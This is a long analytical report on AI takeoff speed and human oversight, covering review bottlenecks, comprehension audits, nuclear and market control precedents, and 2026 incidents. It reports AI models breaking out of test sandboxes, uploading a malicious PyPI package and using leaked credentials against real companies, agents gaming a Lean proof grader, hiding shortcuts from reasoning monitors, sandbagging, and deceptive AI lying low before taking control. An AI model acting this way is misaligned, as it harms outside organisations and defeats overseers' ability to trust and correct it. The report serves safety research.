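Review lengthens the work by a quarter in the first generation, but by the tenth it turns a five-hour job into a four-week one. The fixed review period sets a minimum generation time, which is enough to prevent the runaway growth that Ord's theorem describes. But it also means that human review causes nearly all of the delay in the later generations, so it will be the obvious thing to cut for managers who want to go faster.

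A rival that reviews each system for one week finishes in 42 weeks, so the more careful company would need a 30-week head start to finish at the same time. The rival is only three weeks ahead after the first generation, but when it finishes its tenth, the careful company is two weeks into its fourth.

Reviewers may also have less and less time for each decision, even if they get four weeks for every generation. The same 20 reviewers have 2,400 hours in four weeks. If the first generation involves 1,200 decisions, they can spend two hours on each. If the number of decisions then doubles with every generation, the tenth involves about 614,000, and each gets 14 seconds. Spending two hours on each would take the reviewers 39 years. In practice, the company would leave most of these decisions to machines and have people check a small sample.

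Review limits how often the system changes, but not how much it changes each time. If each generation doubles some measure of ability, ten generations multiply it by about a thousand. If each generation multiplies it by ten, ten generations multiply it by ten billion, and the company still takes 72 weeks. Reviewers then have the same four weeks to understand a much larger change, and a dangerous ability could appear in full between reviews. To limit the size of each change, the company would need a separate rule, such as a cap on the computing power it puts into each generation.

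### Attention inside an AI company

No real company has reached anything like the tenth generation of the example, but people at Anthropic already struggle to keep up with what their AI systems produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before the company's coding agent came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

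Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Quantity still matters for oversight, because a line of code that adds little value can contain an error. The company says human code review has become a new bottleneck, which it describes as an example of Amdahl's law, the computing principle that the parts of a process that haven't sped up limit the pace of the whole.

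Anthropic responded in part by having Claude read every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. In a retrospective test, this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website for Claude. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so the tool adds something to their work. But the test used ordinary bugs, so it doesn't show how well Claude would detect a flaw that another copy of Claude had deliberately introduced and tried to hide.

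The shortage of attention extends beyond engineers. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, interactive AI agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by doing more "meta-work", which means building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring the agents as they work.

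Wilmers and colleagues found that junior positions now make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and that hiring managers put more weight on judgement and autonomy and less on technical expertise. Good reviewers need judgement, but they also need to know the systems well, and many people learn them by doing junior technical work. In a takeoff lasting several years, a company that hires few juniors now could run short of experienced reviewers near the end.

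In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced figures for how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), the company sampled about 15,000 research and development tasks from internal records and chat messages and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

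By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* points out that a person can do all of this without understanding the work. The measurement also relies on Claude to study and grade the tasks.

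People see little of the agents' work. One automated system checks actions before agents carry them out and can block dangerous ones. IT之家 reports that it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion agent decisions in August, which comes to more than 20,000 blocked actions. Another system analyses completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. The roughly 50 with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

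People therefore review about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading them all would require more than 400 full-time staff. Having people read only the top 50 may be a sensible use of their time, but if the most dangerous transcript of the week is ranked 51st, no person reads it.

The low rate of blocked actions is also hard to interpret without knowing how many dangerous actions the monitor misses, because either well-behaved agents or a poor monitor would produce a low rate. Chan and colleagues suggest a test that could distinguish the two, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company instructs an AI system to sabotage the company's research and checks whether its normal oversight catches the attempt.

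### Fewer comments on more code

Outsiders can examine the same problem in open-source projects, whose code and review records are public. *Comprehension Audits* includes a study of 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. It covers 54,000 to 162,000 accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) per quarter. The study compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

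Over that time, the amount of code from regular contributors rose by a median of 183%. By the end, 17% of pull requests contained traces of AI use. The true share is probably higher, since AI-written code often isn't labeled. The study looked separately at 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 accepted changes in a single quarter.

| Type of change | Share that another person reviewed | Human comments per thousand lines by June 2026, relative to early 2024 |
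|---|---|---|
| No sign of AI use | about 80%, as in early 2024 | 46% |
| Signs of AI use | typically about 8 percentage points lower | 36% |
| High-volume automated accounts | fell below 30%, from about 50% | too few comments for a useful comparison |

The review rate for ordinary contributors barely changed, but the number of comments per line fell by more than half. A manager who tracked only whether a person had reviewed each change would have seen almost no sign of a problem. The gap between changes with and without signs of AI use is less certain, because it disappears when the analysis gives each contributor equal weight. This suggests that a small number of prolific contributors produced the gap. For the automated accounts, the review rate fell less in repositories that stayed active throughout, where people reviewed about 40% of changes.

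Contributors wrote about 2.8 to 3 times as much code as before, and reviewers left 36% to 46% as many comments per line, so the total number of comments rose by perhaps 10% to 30%. This estimate is rough because the figures describe slightly different groups, but reviewers' total effort (H in the formula) seems to have hardly changed, while the amount of code they had to cover (N) nearly tripled.

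Fewer comments per line needn't mean that people read less carefully. AI systems sometimes write longer code for the same purpose, and automated tools may fix small errors before a human reviewer sees them. *Comprehension Audits* calls the decline only suggestive of reduced attention. Open-source projects also differ from AI companies, which can pay people to review code and require them to do it. On the other hand, Anthropic's output per engineer rose eightfold by its own count, not threefold.

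### Reviewers who understand less

An hour of review is less useful if the reviewer no longer understands the subject. *Comprehension Audits* cites randomised experiments by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin on software developers who were learning an unfamiliar programming library. Using AI impaired the developers' understanding of the concepts and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it did not save them significant time.

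Much of a reviewer's work is reading and debugging code. The participants were learning something new, so the experiments don't show that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. In a takeoff, however, much of what reviewers have to understand would be new to them, and they would be learning it with AI help.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make a system harder to oversee, partly because the people in charge of it lose their skills. Some AI researchers now say this is happening to them. *Comprehension Audits* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who said that researchers were losing both the ability and the will to take real ownership of research done by models, and added, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page reports that some of the company's staff also fear losing the deeper skills they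 need to write and criticise code. One said that when producing output is so easy, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something".

Much research on overseeing advanced AI is about systems whose work is too difficult for people to judge. *Comprehension Audits* argues that AI systems could produce too much work for people to review long before the work becomes that difficult. An expert who could understand any one of a thousand experiments might still not have time to understand most of them.

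To remedy this, the paper proposes testing whether people understand a sample of the work. An independent auditor would choose a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models, and question the people responsible for it in a meeting of up to about ninety minutes. They would get too little notice to study for it and could not use AI to answer. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the contribution until they had fixed the problem. Repeated failures could lead the company to withdraw earlier releases.

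Sampling works here because the number of audits doesn't have to grow with the amount of research. If f is the share of contributions that would fail an audit and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance, whether the company has a thousand contributions or a million. With a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits.

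This makes the audits a good way to detect a general loss of understanding. They would be much less likely to catch a single disastrous decision, because the auditors would probably never select it. They also don't require anyone to explain why a model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can do that reliably, so a team could pass without being able to say why its new system sometimes lies.

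No AI company has tried comprehension audits, and they could be too slow for a fast takeoff. The paper suggests giving staff two months to relearn an important system after the expert on it leaves. In the ten-generation example, if the company skipped all review, it would complete the last eight generations in less than two months.

### Will people remain the bottleneck?

If human review is the slowest part of AI development, it also slows the takeoff, as long as companies keep it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects that companies will have little choice but to keep it. In a September 2026 note responding to Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan argued that AI can take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, but that people will continue to do the essential, hard-to-define work between these tasks. In this view, AI development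 would still have to wait for people even if AI did every task Anthropic measures.

Narayanan's main precedent is software engineering, where many teams already have AI write almost all of their code yet still need engineers. These teams release software only moderately faster, and it isn't clear that users are better off. Narayanan also notes that by most measures science as a whole has slowed even as individual researchers became more productive. AI could make this slowdown worse if everyone uses similar models and their ideas become more alike.

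Narayanan welcomes the bottleneck and considers it essential to staying in control. People don't have to check every task, as long as the process has enough points where they can step in and companies invest in human understanding and in controlling AI. The danger would come with full recursive improvement, a closed loop that runs without people. Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than computing-power thresholds.

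The journalist Kelsey Piper argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (2026) that companies are trying to remove the human bottleneck. According to Piper, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to have AI do most of the work of developing better AI within about two years, while people read the results, review AI-written reports and try to check that the systems are still on task. OpenAI has said it is making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Piper argues that there are not enough people to monitor the number of AI researchers these companies hope to run, so the companies will have to rely on AI to tell them what is happening.

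Piper imagines the head of research at such a company. An AI-written report on the next generation of models arrives, and another comes almost before the first is finished. Each new model speeds up the work, and the reports start to overlap. Two years of work takes two weeks, according to a summary by an AI that nobody is sure they can trust.

Piper and Narayanan both think a closed loop is dangerous and disagree mainly about how close it is. Piper relies largely on what companies say they intend to do, while Narayanan relies on how automation has worked elsewhere. Companies have fallen short of ambitious plans before. But earlier software teams were not using AI to build better AI, so the precedent may not hold for long.

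Narayanan warned that handing more tasks to AI does not necessarily speed up progress. Two months later, METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, which weakens that part of the argument. People may still be the bottleneck, since the most important parts of model training depended on them.

The dispute may depend on whether AI can learn the judgement that Narayanan expects people to keep supplying. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. It rated the answer from Anthropic's best model better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

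The models have become fairly good at suggesting a way out of a researcher's mistake, but the test does not show that they have better judgement than people, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher's choice left room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the grader preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed all the experiments themselves. They closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and the best achievable result, compared with 23% for two human researchers who spent about a week on it. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models. For now, this fits Narayanan's account of what people will still do, but the range of work left to them is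 narrowing.

A human bottleneck doesn't guarantee human oversight. If someone has to approve an AI-written report before each training run, the run has to wait for them whether or not they understand the report. In 2024, leading scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety agreed that no AI system should be able to improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A company could formally meet the approval requirement by having one employee sign off on thousands of changes a day, though *Comprehension Audits* argues that approval without understanding is meaningless.

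## What people can learn from weaker systems before stronger ones arrive

Studying a system closely is worthwhile even if a better one will soon replace it, because people may be able to keep its faults out of its successors. This argument from correction is the main reason to expect a longer takeoff to be safer. In a longer takeoff, faults appear while AI systems are still too weak to do great harm, people study and fix them, and the fixes carry over to stronger systems. By the time a system could do irreversible damage, its developers have spent years practising on milder versions of the same problems.

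The argument has four premises, and a fault that fails any one of them goes uncorrected.

| Premise | How it can fail | Effect of a longer takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Faults show early | A fault appears only in very capable systems | None by itself |
| People recognise them | Tests miss the fault, or people misread its cause | Helps if people use the time to look |
| Fixes take less time than the next generation | Developers finish the next system first | Helps if each generation also takes longer |
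| Lessons transfer | The next system works differently, or the fix suits only the old one | None by itself |

If each of the four premises held for 80% of faults, independently of the others, people would correct about 41% of faults. Unlimited time for repairs would raise this only to 51%, because the other three premises could still fail.

### Who looks for the faults

The length of a takeoff also affects who works on preventing AI from taking control. In a fast takeoff, the risk never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who are already worried do most of the research. In a slow one, milder forms of the problem appear first in commercial products, and companies have to deal with them whether or not anyone there thinks about extinction.

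A company that trains a system to answer difficult questions will probably use its existing AI to help grade the answers, because its staff already use AI for similar tasks. Nobody needs to persuade it to try this, so safety researchers would do more good by working out which parts of the problem companies will neglect. To do that, they have to predict which ideas will be obvious to which people, as well as answer technical questions.

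Companies mostly fix the faults that their customers notice. If a social network ranks posts by clicks and users dislike the result, it changes the ranking. If the feed shows people only what they already agree with, they will like it, so there is less pressure to change it. A harm that nobody traces back to the feed creates no pressure. Developers keep adjusting a product until the complaints stop, which happens when the faults are gone or when users can't see them. But people who use AI every day do notice when it is slightly off, and small accidents tend to persuade people who ignored arguments about the risks.

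Commercial fixes may also be too specific to carry over to other systems. A team might add a thousand patches to a self-driving car's software until it drives well, but a patch that makes the car look at street signs does nothing for a system that writes code.

Some learning takes time no matter how many people work on it. A takeoff of any length is too short if it ends before the necessary research does. Findings can also take a long time to gain acceptance, as plate tectonics did among geologists, where it took decades. In AI, every developer able to train a dangerous system would have to accept the lesson and apply it.

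### Faults that turned up in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases of Claude models breaking into outside organisations' real systems. Anthropic found a fourth case in August. All four happened during "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

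In the case that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation.

Something similar happened when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

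These cases support the premise that faults appear early. The damage was small compared with what a much more capable system could cause, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide the evidence in the four incidents it investigated first. It had also seen milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier models.

Anthropic did less well at recognising the faults. When it released Mythos 5 in June, it rated the model's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or helping users do harm, as low and similar to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. Its tests had never combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the situation was simulated or real. The fourth incident happened in January, and nobody noticed it for about seven months. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing the incidents.

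Anthropic also misread the incidents at first. In July, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models were reckless in pursuing their tasks and that their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that justified continuing.

Researchers reached this conclusion partly by rerunning the models from points in the original transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7, by contrast, identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission. In reruns, it acted against the company's website about 69% of the time. Adding a record that showed the business was years old left the rate at 67%, but a banner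 saying that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

Because Opus 4.7 already recognised real systems, teaching it to do so would have done little good. It needed to check whether it was allowed to access them.

### How quickly the behaviour improved

Anthropic built simulated versions of the incidents to see whether newer models did better. One was a security exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Another set of tasks required the model to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

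| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the security exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2, released in November, did well on another test. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used credentials or files from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, down from 39% for Mythos 5 five months earlier.

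It is less clear how much of this improvement came from people finding and fixing a fault. Mythos 5 was unusually bad, so almost any successor would have looked better. In the security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions more often than Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had. Anthropic warns against reading much into the exact rates, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had been declining before the company tracked it closely, and it never identified a single root cause.

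Anthropic did find one likely contributor. While developing Mythos 5, it trained one version with some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish a task, and another without them. The version without the exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake.

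A later experiment supports this. Researchers took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 that averaged 5.2 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst. Training it with more exercises of this kind lowered the average to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. So the company had part of the remedy before the fault caused trouble, but dropped it because its tests were not sensitive enough to detect the benefit.

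There was also little time between releases to learn from the incidents. Mythos 5.1 came out 12 weeks after Mythos 5 and a month after the first disclosure, and Mythos 5.2 followed 10 weeks later. METR's independent investigation of the incidents was due to take at least 8 weeks, most of the time between two releases. Security measures changed faster. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes made within about a month, including monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

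The improvements varied between incidents. Anthropic put newer models into the old transcripts just before the harmful steps. Opus 5 always held back when it replaced Mythos 5, but almost never when it replaced an unreleased research model, where the older Opus 4.6 held back about 85% of the time. Someone who had tested Opus 5 only on the worst incident, the one involving Mythos 5, would have thought the problem was solved.

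### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of bad behaviour in tests is reassuring only if the model would behave the same way elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines this problem in Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity to score how far it treated each situation as a test. The suspicion of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

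cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of what this suspicion does to the model's behaviour. The effect could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs, and only when it does not suspect a test. If it suspects one in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in about 5% of the rest. If it suspects one in 95% of runs, it misbehaves in 60% of the rest. The same test result would then come from a fairly safe model or a very dangerous one.

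Suspecting a test could also make a model look worse than it is. In the simulated security exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. If they can reliably recognise real systems, they may behave better in the real world than those results suggest. However, Mythos 5 described the real internet as a simulation while attacking it, which is a reason not to count on this.

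### Removing the sign and leaving the fault

A correction can also fail while appearing to succeed. Suppose a model takes shortcuts and often mentions them in its written reasoning. Its developer then trains it with a penalty for every shortcut the reasoning mentions.

Training reinforces whatever behavior earns a better score. If a model loses points when its reasoning mentions a shortcut, it can avoid the loss by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. Leaving out the mention is often easier than doing the task properly. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would see the same improvement in both cases.

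Written reasoning can mislead people even without such a penalty. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. The model's reasoning had led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers showed the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half.

Hidden faults can also make up a growing share of the total even when every correction works as intended. Suppose a system starts with 90 visible faults and 10 hidden ones. Each round of correction removes 90% of the visible faults and, by luck, 10% of the hidden ones. After three rounds, almost no visible faults remain, but about seven hidden ones do. The system is much safer than before, but people could mistake it for nearly perfect. Another three rounds would remove only about two more hidden faults, so a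 longer takeoff would help little unless people also found better ways to detect them.

### Having AI do the safety research

The early systems in a takeoff could do much of the safety research needed for the later ones. If they worked ten times as fast as people, they would do ten years' worth of human research in one year, so a takeoff that seems too short for that research might be long enough. Claude agents have already outperformed human researchers on one open safety problem, though people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

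Anthropic's search for more incidents was a simpler job of this kind. The company scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. People spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 800 years of full-time work. But an earlier search by AI agents had missed the group of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. The company discovered this only while gathering material for METR.

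People therefore have to check the AI's research, and some of it is much easier to check than the rest. An engineer can try to exploit a security hole that an AI reports, and a computer can verify a formal proof. Nobody can run a comparable test of a claim that some training method will keep a far more capable system under control, because that system does not exist yet. Honest mistakes or deliberately poor work could go unnoticed.

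Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls the second possibility "diffuse sandbagging", which means deliberately underperforming across many tasks. The company judges that its safeguards would probably prevent this from causing a catastrophe. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. The review is useful as criticism but can't settle whether Claude is trustworthy.

Developers can have several AI systems criticise one another's work, which should catch errors the systems don't share, but systems trained on similar data by the same company may share many. The approach is most convincing if people start with research they can check, and give the systems harder questions only after they have done well on that research. This takes time, and human reviewers are already short of time.

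### The first system that could take control

The most serious objection is that the first system able to take control from people will be in a different position from all those tested before it, whose attempts would have failed. The objection would apply even if developers had corrected every fault they could find. People correct weaker systems that misbehave, so a system with goals they would want to change has a reason to behave well. Testers would see the same good behaviour from a trustworthy system and from one that was waiting for a chance to take control. They can't give a system a real chance as a test, and it may recognise a fake one.

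*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an AI with an IQ of 200 that wants to destroy humanity and thinks it would need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could do it. Its IQ doubles every six months, so its best plan is to lie low for a year, and perhaps to pretend to be less intelligent than it is. If its IQ instead doubled every three years, it would lie low for six years, and people would collect six times as much misleading evidence of good behaviour.

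Ability rises smoothly in this example, but Yudkowsky also expects jumps. The Wright brothers built the first plane that could fly at all, rather than enlarging one that almost worked. If the first dangerous AI also depends on a new idea, people may learn little about it from years of experience with earlier systems.

Christiano answers that sudden jumps happen mostly in abilities that nobody has been trying to improve. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for technology, so a small change could produce a large gain. AI companies are trying hard to make their systems useful and would already have taken any easy gain, so usefulness should rise fairly smoothly.

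This is a good reason to expect people to see powerful AI coming, but it is less reassuring about how that AI will behave. Christiano accepts that features nobody is optimising can change rapidly, and a hidden willingness to seize control could be one of them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, raises a similar worry about the company's tests for biological weapons, on which each model scores a little higher than the last. Mowshowitz expects a step change at some point and doubts that the tests will catch it in advance.

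The objection is weaker if deception develops gradually. Before any AI is good at hiding its aims, some will probably be bad at it, and people will catch them. The 2026 incidents are consistent with this, since the models left plenty of evidence of what they had done, but they support it only weakly because successful deception would leave no record. If people respond to catching a deceptive AI by training it until the obvious signs disappear, they may get a better deceiver, just as penalizing a model for mentioning shortcuts may produce one that takes them without saying so.

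Researchers can also create faulty systems on purpose. Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat for high scores, then gave it a simplified simulation of a cyberattack that OpenAI's models had carried out on the AI company Hugging Face. The variant attacked in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models did. Experiments like this can show where a fault comes from and whether monitors would catch it, without waiting for it to appear by accident. But they can't show what a system would do if it had a real chance of winning.

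### Would ten years be enough?

People also disagree about how much even a very long time would help. Suppose developers stopped at roughly human-level AI for ten years and used that AI to work out how to control more capable systems. Critics of Yudkowsky say his view implies that humanity would still fail. A more sympathetic reading is that he would still expect failure, but would consider success noticeably more likely than without the ten years.

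One reason for this pessimism is that researchers might not do the work needed to keep human-level systems safely under control for that long. Another is that the most important missing work may be closer to philosophy than engineering, such as working out what it would mean for a far more capable mind to be safe. AI might be able to do only part of that work. Each step may also depend on the one before, so ten times as many assistants might not finish it ten times sooner. Given the stakes, some people would consider a thousand years of careful work reasonable, and would see both three years and ten years as far too short.

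Those who are more hopeful think people could get a lot of useful work out of human-level AI in ten years while keeping it under control. They think a ten-year pause may be the best achievable option, even if a thousand years would be better. They also distinguish between claiming that more time is necessary and claiming that humanity would be foolish not to take it. If there is a 15% chance that safety requires a very long period of step-by-step work, a long pause could easily be justified. But someone who cannot secure one may do more good by preparing for the other 85% of cases. In many of those, companies will fix the faults their customers notice, so the most valuable work would be finding faults that nobody has noticed.

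## When to rely on human judgement and when on controls built in advance

Finding a fault is only part of oversight, because someone or something also has to respond when the fault causes trouble. Engineers in older fields have a rule for choosing between a person and a machine. They count on a person only if the time available is longer than the time that person needs:

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

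The time available to respond runs from the first sign of a problem until the harm becomes irreversible. If the people in charge need longer than that, an engineered control has to respond instead, or someone has to redesign the process to give them more time.

A longer takeoff gives people more time for some decisions but not for others. Suppose a takeoff consists of ten evenly spaced generations of AI systems.

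| Decision | Time available in a one-year takeoff | Time available in a ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to train the next system | about five weeks | a year |
| Whether to pass a law before the takeoff is half over | six months | five years |
| Whether to stop an agent that is breaking into a network | minutes | minutes |

An agent that can break into a network in minutes can do so however long the takeoff lasts. A longer takeoff helps with such events only by giving engineers more time to build and test controls beforehand.

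Response times also vary, so an average can be misleading. If a team has 20 minutes to respond, and takes 10 minutes nine times out of ten but 40 minutes the tenth time, it will be too late one time in ten even though its average is 13 minutes.

### The 30-minute rule in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers apply this rule formally. To show that a reactor can survive an accident such as a burst pipe, they may assume that an operator will take some action ("take credit" for it) only if the operator would have enough time. ANSI/ANS's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set minimum times for such actions. If an action fails this test, the plant needs an automatic protection system or a different design. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes the 1984 criteria as simple timing requirements for the early stages of design,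 with conservative margins. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to calculate, validate and keep track of the times.

*Early initiation of safety systems*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, advises the agency's inspectors that safety systems should keep a nuclear plant within safe limits for about 30 minutes without relying on operators to start them, adjust them or turn them off. Operators may act sooner, but the plant's safety shouldn't depend on it.

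The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island shows why it matters how long people take to understand a problem. Emergency cooling started automatically within minutes, but the operators misread their instruments, thought the system had too much water and cut the flow. The reactor was also losing coolant through a stuck valve, which nobody closed off for more than two hours. The operators could have done so in seconds if they had known what was wrong.

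The time available can also depend on how bad the accident is. *Item B-17*, a history of the question by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes reactors in which operators had to switch the emergency cooling from one mode to another by hand after a pipe break. How soon they had to do this depended on the size of the break, so the same task could be left to a person in a small accident but not in a large one.

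Nobody can calculate how long a new AI system would need to do irreversible damage, whereas engineers can calculate how fast a reactor loses water. A system acting to avoid correction could also wait until the people who might stop it were asleep. Developers therefore have two reasons to leave a much wider margin than one based on the average response time.

### What happened when markets moved at machine speed

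On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, in what is now called the flash crash. The two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, traced it to one large sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index). The trader used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

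That design made matters worse as trading became more frantic. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If panic raised the volume to 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000, however far the price had fallen.

According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash*, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, even though the program kept selling until 2:51.

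Nobody could have found the cause of the crash during the five-second pause in futures trading, but the pause helped because the market only needed a short break for buyers to come back. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news were driving prices. The SEC approved a longer halt for individual shares that June. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a five-minute stop for any stock whose price moves 10% within five minutes. That is sixty times as long as the futures pause and gives people at least a chance to investigate.

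The futures pause didn't directly address the market for individual shares, where buyers were disappearing at about the same time. Some shares traded for a cent. After the market closed, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below earlier ones. They used human judgement to set that threshold after the event, which a preset control can't do. They had hours to decide because the trades could still be reversed.

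Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had a slower failure on 1 August 2012 and handled it worse. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. Old code on that server began sending unintended orders, and Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which was enough time to switch off the faulty server, but they didn't know which one it was. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, so the old code started running on those as well. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but had never connected it to anything that could stop trading.

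### A mathematics project that agents corrupted in 27 minutes

A Google DeepMind experiment with AI agents had a similar problem in 2026. Researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs (Constantin, 2026, *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*). The agents could post on a shared board, message one another and read a shared library. Whenever a proof passed the automatic grader, the system added it to the library, where all the agents could study it.

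The researchers wanted to see how the agents would collaborate and had not planned to test for cheating. They had told the agents not to cheat, but only the grader enforced this rule.

After about an hour, the agents had honestly solved 37 conjectures. One of them then found a way to make a conjecture trivially true by changing what its symbols meant without changing its wording. The grader accepted the result and the system put it in the library, where other agents could copy the method. Within 27 minutes, no unsolved problems were left. About 14% of the agents cheated, while roughly a quarter objected by checking others' work, refusing to take part or filing complaints.

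A person who checked every half hour could have missed the whole episode. The complaints were a useful warning, but only if someone who could stop the run read them in time. The grader was a fast and consistent control, but its single flaw affected every agent because the library spread whatever the grader approved.

### How people fail and how engineered controls fail

People are most useful when something happens that nobody planned for, as when the exchanges decided which trades to cancel after the flash crash. People can also decide that a goal was wrong. The selling program in the crash did what its designer had specified, and only a person could have judged that nobody wanted this any longer.

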